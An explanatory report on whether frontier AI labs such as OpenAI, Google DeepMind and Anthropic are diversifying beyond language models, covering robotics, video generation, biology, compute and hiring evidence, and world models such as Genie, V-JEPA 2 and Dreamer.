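# Are Frontier AI Labs Diversifying Beyond Large Language Models?

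## What counts as going beyond language models?

The leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got there by training large language models. A language model is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions and solve tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. AI research has always been broader than language models. Other systems predict the shape of a protein, generate video that responds to a player's controls, or turn a camera image into the movement of a robot, and the same companies build some of them. Whether the companies are now diversifying depends a good deal on what counts as diversifying, which in turn depends on what counts as a language model.

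### How a language model is trained

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. Input passes through the layers and comes out as a prediction. When a prediction is wrong, training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most at each point.

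The first stage is pretraining. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the true next token probability p, its penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training lowers the average penalty over trillions of tokens. Grammar, facts and the usual course of an argument all help predict the next token, so the network learns a great deal about each. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

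The leading companies publish little about their own training runs. The best worked example is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of a whole family of models. The larger model has 32 billion parameters. It was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained on a smaller selection rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and then on 100 billion tokens chosen to help it handle long documents. These steps took about 47 days, and everything after them took about nine. The computing cost $2.75 million at rental prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading commercial system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

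Developers next give the base model instruction training, using many requests paired with good replies. The same next-token penalty applies, but only to the words of the reply. *Olmo 3* then adds preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers to shift it towards the better ones.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to make Olmo 3, divides the work between a generator, which produces attempts at a problem, and a trainer, which updates the model on them. Generating the attempts takes most of the time and electricity. The reward may come from human judgements of the answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct.

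*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring rule for training a model on mathematics problems. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned 0.25 for the right format, 0.25 for containing some reasoning and 0.5 for a correct answer. The trainer then subtracted the group's average from each score and divided by the group's standard deviation. If all eight attempts have the right format and some reasoning but only two are correct, those two score 1.0 and the others 0.5, which adjust to about +1.7 and −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the two correct attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the other six. Over many rounds, models learn to write out long intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

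Adding image input to a language model requires few new components. A neural network called an encoder divides a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small second network, the projector, converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for tokens. The model then processes patches and words in one sequence. Developers of most current models train the encoder and the language model together, but Lee and colleagues trained only the projector. It had 50 million parameters, against 743 billion in GLM-5.2, the text-only model to which they attached it. On a test of university-level questions with pictures, the model's accuracy rose from 42.3% without the pictures to 56.8% with them. On tasks that require comparing several images, the pictures added just 1.8 points. Image tokens also became more similar to word tokens as they passed through the model.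 Their average similarity, on a scale where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.91 by layer 77.

Tools require no change to the network. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and ordinary software outside the model runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Developers call this software scaffolding. An agent is a model that works through many such rounds in pursuit of a goal, for example by searching the web or editing files.

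### Which companies are frontier labs?

"Frontier AI" has no agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes in listing several, and some critics regard the term as hype that distracts from present harms. The most usable definition for naming companies comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent inspections of AI developers. That definition covers general-purpose models whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. California's law on frontier models uses computing power instead. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it applies to models that are "designed for generality of output" and trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations.

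Both definitions require generality, so a company that trained only protein models would fall outside them, however good the models were. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes leading models in specialised domains and robots built on such models. That definition is useful for listing risks, but it would not work for this report, because if protein models and robots are part of the frontier by definition, we cannot ask whether frontier companies are moving into them.

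A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose models within about a year of the best available. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that in March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on a leaderboard of human preferences, with Alibaba and DeepSeek a little below. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The one-year limit therefore includes the main Chinese developers most of the time. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies: the six named above (Google as Google DeepMind), Meta, China's Z.ai and France's Mistral. These nine make a reasonable working list, though Mistral is the most doubtful member because its models have at times trailed by more than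 a year.

Startups that build only robot models or only world models are not frontier labs by this definition. Their work is evidence about where the field might go, but it does not show that a frontier lab has diversified.

### Four senses of "beyond"

A lab can go beyond language models in at least four senses:

1. New domain: the lab applies the same model to a kind of work that it did not do before.
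2. New inputs or outputs: the lab keeps the same kind of model but trains it to take in or produce something other than text, such as images or movements.
3. Separate specialised model: the lab trains another model for one domain and maintains it alongside the language model.
4. Different architecture or objective: the lab changes the design of the network, or what the network learns to predict in its main training.

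The words "main training" matter in the last of these because a model that learned to predict text from trillions of tokens, and then practised on mathematics problems, is still a language model in the ordinary meaning of the term. Reinforcement learning already rewards whole answers instead of single tokens, so without those words a strict reader could argue that every leading model has left next-token prediction behind, which would make the category useless.

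Six cases show how the senses apply. Three of them fit one sense best and a second one partly.

| Case | Main sense | Also fits |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that finds software flaws | New domain | |
| A language model that moves a robot arm | New domain | |
| A vision-language-action model (VLA) | New inputs or outputs | Separate specialised model |
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Separate specialised model | Different architecture or objective |
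| An interactive video world model | Different architecture or objective | Separate specialised model |
| A diffusion model that writes text | Different architecture or objective | |

Software is text, so a language model can look for flaws in it without new kinds of input or a new design. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as Axios reported in *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor. Security is a new and consequential domain for GPT-6 Astra, but the same model also updates customer records and prepares slides.

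The robot arm is a less obvious case because movement looks like a new kind of output. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) connected several general-purpose models to a simulated arm in a kitchen. After each movement, the model received images of the scene and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and it replied with seven numbers that set the next movement. The model produced these numbers as text, and outside software turned them into motion, just as it would run a web search, so the arm is a tool that the language model uses. The models had no robotics training, and their success rate on complete tasks ranged from 0 to 5.5%. A higher rate would not change the classification, which depends on how the model connects to the arm. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) makes the same comparison with calculators and web search, and argues that the newest models are starting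 to overcome the old objections to this approach.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) does the same job in a different way. Its developers take a language model with vision and train it further on robot data so that it outputs movements directly. It is the same kind of model with a new output, but the further training produces a different set of weights, usually suited to particular robots, which the lab must maintain separately. In a count of models, it would therefore be a specialised one.

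AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the clearest example of a separate specialised model. It predicts the structures of proteins and, in its third version, other biological molecules, but it cannot hold a conversation or write a program. Its design and training objective also differ from a language model's, but its developers chose them to suit the problem, not to propose a new basis for AI in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks, such as finding where a small molecule will bind. This stretches the term a long way, since all those tasks lie within molecular biology.

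An interactive video world model generates the next moments of a scene in response to what the user does. It learns from sequences of images and actions, so its objective differs from a language model's. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li contrasts the "statistical structure of text" with that of space and time. At present such a model is also a separate product for games or robot training. The difference in objective matters more than the separate product, because some of the strongest supporters of world models think AI needs this kind of learning and cannot get it from text.

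Text diffusion models differ from ordinary language models only in their method. They perform the same task, with the same inputs and outputs, but refine a noisy draft step by step instead of adding one token at a time. Many people would still call them language models because they generate language. This report uses the term for models trained to predict the next token, so it classes text diffusion as a change of objective.

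### One question, four answers

If entering a new domain counts as diversifying, the labs are plainly doing it. OpenAI, for example, presents one model for programming, science, security and office work. But this kind of expansion makes a lab more dependent on its language model, because each new use adds to the return on the same investment. If diversifying means handling new kinds of input or output, the labs have already done much of it. Image input is now routine, but movement as an output is much less common.

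Google, OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how much they build specialised models separate from their language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses evidence up to December 2025, lists examples of AI systems under six headings: language, images, video, robotics, biological molecules and agents. Google has entries under all six, OpenAI under four, and Anthropic under two, both built on its language models. The list is not exhaustive, but a single "yes" or "no" could not describe all three companies.

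The most visible attempts at a different architecture or objective are outside the frontier labs. Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company devoted to world models, as ABC News reports, and Li founded World Labs. Two of the field's best-known scientists therefore chose to pursue the idea elsewhere, though this does not prove that the labs neglect it, since they do their own research of this kind.

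A lab can also enter robotics without diversifying its models. It could connect its existing language model to a robot, whereas controlling the same robot with a vision-language-action model (VLA) would mean building another model.

The difference matters in practice for safety because researchers developed most current safety methods on language models. For example, OpenAI uses automatic monitors that check GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning as well as its actions, but a protein predictor or a video model writes no reasoning to check. Such methods can still be applied when labs use language models in new domains, but may not be when labs build other kinds of model.

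## Where do the frontier labs put their effort?

Google DeepMind appears to train the widest range of specialised models of any frontier lab. OpenAI has shut down its video generator and moved its robotics researchers into the group that builds its main models. Judging by its publications, Anthropic trains no specialised models. Labs rarely disclose how they divide their spending, so a comparison has to start from what they have released and whom they are trying to hire.

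### The labs compared

The table lists each company's main examples and is not complete. Microsoft and ByteDance are outside the working list of nine frontier labs, but both develop models on a large scale. The last column comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates the computing capacity of five labs as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Company | Work outside language models | Separate models or uses of the main one? | Capacity, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
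|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Robotics; video generation until 2026 | Separate at first, now shifting to the main model | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | Robotics, protein structure, video generation | Mostly separate | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | Biology | Uses of the main model | 1.19 million |
| Meta | World models (V-JEPA 2), protein structure (ESMFold) | Separate | 1.00 million |
| xAI | Video generation | Separate | 0.62 million |
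| Microsoft | Weather (Aurora), new materials (MatterGen) | Separate | No estimate |
| ByteDance | Video generation, protein structure and design | Separate | No estimate |
| Alibaba | Video generation (Wan) | Separate | No estimate |
| DeepSeek | A stake in a robot maker | Neither | No estimate |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of error. Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Epoch AI does not know exactly how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other AI work.

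Video generation is the most common sideline. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that by spring 2026, ByteDance, xAI, Google and the Chinese company Kling all had models well ahead of OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, which ranked 19th on a public leaderboard. DeepSeek has stayed closest to language models. In 2026 it bought shares in the robot maker Unitree for about 141 million yuan (roughly $21 million), but the deal did not give it a robot model.

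Google DeepMind's robotics work centres on Gemini Robotics, a family of vision-language-action models (VLAs) launched in 2025. The second generation, which followed in 2026, can control a robot's whole body. The lab is also designing hardware. It was advertising nine robotics jobs in March 2026, and *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) inferred from them that the lab was building a humanoid with dexterous hands.

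Scientific American, following a report in the Financial Times, says Google DeepMind has dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold group, its most famous specialised team, after eight years and a Nobel Prize. Some members left the company. Others moved to different projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Alphabet, so at least part of the expertise remains within Alphabet. Meta went further in 2023, when it laid off the team behind ESMFold.

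Anthropic has moved into biology without training a separate model for it. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), the company says it aims to help with the routine work between discoveries, using agents that run on Claude. It then formed its own biology group in spring 2026 and built a laboratory. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the group wants to find out whether general AI models can speed up discovery, and a single team does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. This training improves Anthropic's main model in a new domain rather than producing a second model.

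When Anthropic needs a specialised model, it uses one that others have built. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 target molecules and succeeded with 14, using openly available specialist models. Horsman's *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026) lists more than half a dozen of these models, including Protenix and PXDesign from ByteDance and ESMFold from Meta, so Anthropic's result depended partly on models its competitors had trained. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal general-purpose model rewrote the code of more than 30 such open-source models, making them about four times faster on average.

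None of these announcements describes a specialised model that Anthropic trained itself. An unpublished one could exist, and the company's plans may be changing. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. When The Next Web published *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, neither he nor the company had disclosed his role.

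### OpenAI's robots and the end of Sora

OpenAI worked on robots before it concentrated on language models. This work began with a 2016 research plan that included a robot able to do basic housework, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), a history published by the Chinese business site Huxiu. The team trained control policies in simulation, where it could run many attempts at once without damaging equipment, and then transferred them to real hardware. In 2018 its robotic hand, Dactyl, learned to turn a block to a chosen position.

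By October 2019 Dactyl could manipulate a Rubik's cube. To prepare it for the real world, the researchers kept changing the friction, the weight of objects and other physical properties in the simulation, a method called automatic domain randomisation. The hand made mistakes but kept going when they put a glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or prodded it with a toy giraffe. A separate algorithm chose the moves, and Dactyl only had to carry them out.

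OpenAI ended its robotics research in 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founders, later said the reason was a shortage of data. Every attempt on a real robot takes time, space and equipment, and what a policy learns with one robot hand may not work with another. The internet already held an enormous amount of text. OpenAI released GPT-3 in the same year and put its resources into language models.

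For a few years OpenAI left robot hardware to other companies. Its start-up fund led a $23.5 million investment in the robot maker 1X in 2023. In February 2024 OpenAI joined a $675 million funding round for another robot maker, Figure, and agreed to develop models for its humanoids. Figure ended the partnership a year later, arguing that a robot's AI and hardware had to be developed together.

By then OpenAI was building a second robotics team. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, dates the restart to 2024, while The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* dates it to January 2025. One date may refer to the first hires and the other to a working team. This time OpenAI set out to collect data from real robots operated remotely by people. It started work on a San Francisco laboratory to do this in February 2025. By January 2026 about 100 people worked there in three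 shifts, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), which cites a Business Insider investigation.

OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and turned it into an app in September 2025. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January 2026 downloads had dropped 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell by more than half, while the service lost roughly $1 million a day.

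In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. It had already diverted Sora's computing power to a new general-purpose model, code-named Spud. The Sora team had proposed a replacement that would generate videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI decided that training another video model would cost too much. The closure also ended a deal in which Disney would have invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

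OpenAI kept the researchers, who moved to what the company called "world simulation research to advance robotics". The reasoning was that a model needs some implicit grasp of how objects move to produce realistic video. 宋 describes a two-step plan in which a model like Sora would first acquire this grasp, and OpenAI would then distil it into a robot policy by training the policy to reproduce what the larger model has learned.

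On 31 May 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly introduced the group as OpenAI Robotics. It had grown out of the world simulation programme, which Aditya Ramesh led. Its first goal was a robot that could help skilled workers build infrastructure, and its long-term goal was a personal robot for everyone. A search for "robotics" on OpenAI's careers page returned 11 openings in May. By 19 September it returned 27, according to 虎嗅's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026). OpenAI wanted people to design gears and motors, run a supply chain and maintain the stations where it collected robot data. In October Altman confirmed that the company was developing a humanoid, according to *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026). He is aiming for a first public demonstration in 2027.

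On 13 November, 166 days after Altman's announcement, Shao reported that OpenAI had disbanded the stand-alone robotics team. The researchers joined the main research team under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware staff joined the larger Applied organisation under Greg Brockman, the president. The change seems to have come quickly, since OpenAI had reserved a booth at a robotics conference that week and left it empty.

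OpenAI gave a technical reason for moving researchers to the teams that build its general-purpose models. At the start of the year, those researchers had thought that models such as Sora were the best route to better robots. Since then, the company said, GPT-6 Astra and its other general-purpose models had proved directly usable for robotics.

### Retreat or absorption?

OpenAI says the reorganisation will speed up its work on robots, and some evidence supports this. It stopped its robotics research altogether in 2020, but in 2026 it reassigned the staff and kept the humanoid project. The timing also fits. A month before the news broke, researchers at Nvidia had reported that GPT-6 Astra outperformed a specialised robot policy in a simulated test. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably sees robotics as "no longer a special problem" and expects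 its general models to handle it, much as they already handle legal or financial work.

The case for a retreat is mostly about money. OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, and it was seeking new investment and preparing for a possible stock-market listing in early 2027. Altman had told staff in 2025 to abandon "side quests". Sora is an uncomfortable precedent, because its researchers moved to a longer-term project in March and that project lost its separate team eight months later. In an April 2026 interview, Altman compared the Sora decision with the earlier one to drop robotics for GPT-3, and said both were made to concentrate computing power. An OpenAI engineer pointed out after the reorganisation that 15 robotics jobs were still open, but *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026) compares that number with more than 800 openings across the company.

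Both explanations are probably true. Financial pressure gave OpenAI a reason to look for duplicated work, and progress in its main models gave it a plausible place to put the researchers. 宋 reaches a similar conclusion. The outside evidence does not show how much each mattered, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in stressing the technical reason while it is seeking investment.

On either reading, OpenAI has moved away from training separate models for robots and towards using its main model in a new domain. Its range of models is shrinking while its range of products grows, with a humanoid and a portable consumer device in development. Looking only at the products would therefore give the impression that OpenAI is diversifying quickly.

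OpenAI's bet that it can do without a specialised robotics model may fail. Robotics practitioners told 宋 that GPT models help with robot problems but are still far from replacing models made for robots. If OpenAI does need a specialised model, its main research team would train it. The 2027 demonstration will be informative mainly if OpenAI discloses what kind of model is controlling the robot.

### How can diversification be measured?

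Computing power is the most direct measure of a lab's effort, since every line of AI research uses it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, and another $1.8 billion on computing to run its products. The research and development estimate starts from press reports of investor documents, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI spreads its research costs over several years in its accounts, so Epoch AI assumed that it actually spent $2 billion on research computing in 2024.

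Only about 10% of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. No public information shows how much of the remaining 90% went to work on language models.

Even for a released model, estimates of training compute can be very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training Sora Turbo, a version of Sora from late 2024, took between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. Its range for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model that year, is 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. Sora Turbo may therefore have needed anywhere from a tenth of the low estimate for GPT-4o to twice the high one.

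Denain and Wu give a formula for turning such figures into money:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Sora Turbo's final training run would have cost about $1.6 million to $160 million if it used H100s at $2 an hour, running at 35% of their peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. That is between 0.03% and 3% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development, and it excludes the experiments that led up to the final run.

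MiniMax, a smaller Chinese company, shows that a language model developer can spend a large share of its training money on another kind of model. Denain and Wu estimate that training its video model Hailuo 02 cost about $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million, or around 40% of what MiniMax spent on final training runs for its 2025 models. The Hailuo models also brought in about a third of the company's revenue. Denain and Wu think that spending on a model tends to follow its commercial importance. Sora fits that pattern, since it was unprofitable and later lost its computing power.

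MiniMax's total research spending became public only because the company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Listings by OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore improve the evidence, but they may not show how much the companies spend beyond language models. Epoch AI can sort companies' spending into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, but none of these categories separates spending on robots from spending on chatbots.

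A field's share of spending can also be misleading when budgets are growing this fast. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If robotics' share halved, its computing budget would still grow by about 50%. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so even a very small share would pay for a serious biology programme.

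Job adverts are more specific about the work, but they show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs. One advert can lead to ten hires or none, and a fully staffed team may not advertise at all. In March 2026 Denain and Hutcheson found that OpenAI had seven openings in robotics, 15 for its consumer device and 21 for its own chips. Anthropic's adverts suggested a focus on improving its existing products. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, with 28% of openings at OpenAI and 31% at Anthropic. Research made up 7% and 12% respectively.

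The results also depend on how people sort the job adverts. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a personal newsletter whose author sorted them with an AI tool, counted 36% of Google DeepMind's openings as research and only 6% as sales and marketing. Google's existing sales force sells Gemini, so Google DeepMind has little need to hire its own, and the low sales share may not reflect different priorities. The newsletter also found hardware openings only at Google DeepMind, which is hard to reconcile with Denain and Hutcheson's figures for OpenAI unless the two counts date from different months or define hardware differently.

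OpenAI's job adverts were misleading evidence of its plans. Its robotics openings more than doubled between May and September 2026, but the company disbanded the robotics team in November. Some of the adverts were still online afterwards.

Counts of scientific papers probably exaggerate how much the labs have diversified, because labs have published specialised systems such as AlphaFold in detail but, for commercial reasons, say little about how they train their main models. Counting papers would make Google DeepMind look less dependent on Gemini than its budget might suggest. Investments and acquisitions have clear dates and often clear prices, but a lab can use them to avoid doing the work in-house, as OpenAI did at first with its stake in Figure.

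Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on the company's podcast in December 2025 that about half of its effort goes into scaling and half into innovation. This is one of the few figures any leader has given for a lab's work as a whole, but it does not show how much of that work goes beyond language models. A better way to train Gemini would count as innovation, and training a larger video model would count as scaling.

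## What are world models, and who builds them?

A world model predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Three of the frontier labs build them, in different forms. Google DeepMind's models generate video that a user can steer, Meta's predict compact descriptions of what a camera will record next, and Alibaba's is a language model trained to imitate software. Nvidia and World Labs, which are not frontier labs, also build world models.

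World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea of world models to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularising the term in AI. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on images. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they showed an agent could learn entirely inside the simulation the model generated.

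### How an agent plans with a world model

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, starts from the state of an environment at time t, written s_t. The agent takes an action a_t, and the environment moves to a new state with some probability:

s_{t+1} ~ p(· | s_t, a_t)

A world model is a learned approximation of p. In practice an agent never has access to the full state (a robot's camera cannot show what is behind a box, for example), so the model has to work from the history of observations and actions, h_t. It can predict the next observation, p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t), or it can encode the history as a list of numbers z_t in latent space and predict the next list, p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t). Training compares each prediction with what happened next.

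A policy, π(a_t | h_t, g), selects an action given the history and a goal g. Unlike a world model, it need not predict the action's consequences. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy.

An agent with a world model can plan in a loop:

1. Propose several sequences of actions.
2. Use the model to predict where each sequence leads.
3. Score each predicted outcome by its distance from the goal.
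4. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence.
5. Observe the result and start again.

Suppose a robot has to push a block to a mark 10 cm away. Each push can be 2, 4 or 6 cm long, and the model predicts that the block moves exactly as far as the robot pushes it. The robot looks two pushes ahead and considers four of the nine possible sequences:

| Pushes | Predicted position | Distance from the mark |
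|---|---|---|
| 2 cm, then 2 cm | 4 cm | 6 cm |
| 4 cm, then 2 cm | 6 cm | 4 cm |
| 6 cm, then 4 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm |
| 6 cm, then 6 cm | 12 cm | 2 cm |

The robot chooses 6 then 4 and makes the first push. The gripper slips, and the block moves only 4 cm. A new camera image shows the block at 4 cm, so the robot scores the same sequences again from there. 6 then 4 would end at 14 cm, but 4 then 2 would end at 10 cm, so the robot pushes 4 cm and checks again. If the robot had finished its original plan, the block would have stopped at 8 cm.

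Engineers call this loop model predictive control. It works well despite small errors, but the computation required grows quickly as the planner looks further ahead. With three possible pushes at each step, there are nine sequences of two pushes and 59,049 sequences of ten. Real robot arms have far more than three options, because a typical command contains six numbers for the position and orientation of the hand and one for the gripper. Planners therefore test a sample of sequences, and often use the best of them to choose a better sample.

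### Generated video: Google DeepMind's Genie

Genie predicts video frames. Most video is awkward to train on because it comes without a record of actions. A recording of a game, for example, shows a character jumping but not which button the player pressed. The original Genie, from 2024, learned its own set of actions instead. One part of the network compared successive frames and compressed the change between them into a short code. Another part predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Because the code could hold very little information, it came to represent simple changes such as moving left or jumping. A player could then choose a code, and the model would generate the next frame. Zhu notes that connecting such codes to the commands of a real machine is a further problem.

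Genie 2 could turn a single image into a playable world controlled by keyboard and mouse, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Its scenes stayed consistent for up to a minute. Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and ran at 24 frames per second. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, the model generates one frame at a time and takes into account up to a minute of earlier frames, or about 1,440. This should keep a room looking the same when the user turns away and back, even though no game engine keeps track of it. The public first got access in January 2026, when Google opened Project Genie to American subscribers of its most expensive AI plan (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026).

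Google announced the latest version, Genie 4, on 28 October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that Genie 4 adds sound, including dialogue between characters, and more natural human movement. Users can change the weather or add a person by typing a request while the scene is running. At launch only selected testers could use it.

Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes. Gangwar calls this double Genie 3's limit, but Google DeepMind said in 2025 that Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for "multiple minutes". Gangwar may be comparing it with Project Genie, which limited each session to 60 seconds. The consistency limit has not grown much in over a year, and Google warns that longer sessions can still produce visual inconsistencies.

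Google's Genie world models are becoming more closely tied to its general-purpose models. Genie 4 builds on Gemini Omni, Google's model for generating media. When a user asks for a complicated event, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks it into steps, monitors the scene as Genie generates it and revises the steps if the user intervenes.

### Prediction in latent space: Meta's V-JEPA 2

A colour frame at Genie 3's resolution contains about 2.8 million numbers (1,280 × 720 pixels with three colour values each). Most of them do not matter to a robot picking up a cup. Many are also impossible to predict, such as those that depend on exactly how leaves move outside a window. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, therefore predicts a compact description of the video in latent space without reconstructing the pixels. JEPA stands for "joint-embedding predictive architecture", a design that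 Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 while at Meta.

In training, software hides parts of a video clip. An encoder turns the visible parts into latent representations, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the representations of the hidden parts. Another copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and provides the target. The objective is to minimise the average difference between the two:

loss = | predicted representation − target representation |

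If the encoder gave every clip the same representation, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero, even though the system had learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 guards against it by making the copy a slowly updated average of the main encoder and by never adjusting the copy directly to reduce the error. Zhu describes a newer model, LeWorldModel, which instead forces the representations to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

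Meta first pretrained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, after which it could predict video but not the effects of actions. Meta then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms and records of the arms' movements, so that the model could predict the result of a movement. To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The system encodes the picture and runs the planning loop, scoring each sequence of actions by how closely its predicted representation matches the picture's.

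Meta tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had not contributed training data. The robots picked up and placed objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. Planning each movement with latent prediction took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes using a video-generating model from Nvidia, but that is still too slow for most practical work. The researchers also had to supply pictures of intermediate steps, such as the hand holding the object, so the robots did not work out the whole task alone.

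Leaving out detail is also risky, because an encoder can keep what is easy to predict and discard something the robot needs. Zhu calls a representation "control sufficient" if an agent using it could do as well as one with the full history. V-JEPA 2's training objective does not guarantee such a representation, because it includes no task or reward.

### Imagined practice: Dreamer

Planning at every step is slow because the agent has to repeat the search. Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses the world model during training instead. The agent first acts in the real environment, or in a game, and records what happens. Dreamer trains the world model on these recordings to predict the next latent state and the reward. It then trains the policy inside the model. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the resulting state and reward, and the policy chooses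 again. Reinforcement learning updates the policy using the predicted rewards. The updated policy then collects new data in the real environment or game, which improves the model.

Early versions of Dreamer also learned to reconstruct the original image from the latent state, which prevents collapse because a constant representation could not reproduce different images. But the policy trains only on latent states, so the system can simulate experience without generating images. After training, the policy picks actions without search.

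The third version, DreamerV3, was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Collecting diamonds requires a long sequence of steps, from gathering wood to making an iron pickaxe. Dreamer 4 did it in 2025 using only recorded play. Its policy was trained inside the world model and did not interact with the real game until the test.

Google DeepMind's MuZero mastered several board games without being given the rules. Zidan and colleagues explain that it predicts only the quantities it needs for planning. A world model can therefore be very good for making decisions even if it is useless for making pictures.

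### 3D scenes and robot data

World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, released Marble in November 2025. Marble turns text, photographs or video into a 3D scene that a user can explore. It stores the scene as Gaussian splats, which are large numbers of small, soft-edged coloured blobs, and adds a collision mesh, a set of solid surfaces that physics software can use. Unlike Genie's worlds, the scene is stored, so a room does not change when the user looks away. But a Marble scene does not predict much by itself. World Labs describes a workflow for training robots in which developers import a scene into Nvidia's Isaac Sim, add the robot and movable objects, and use Nvidia's software to simulate the physics.

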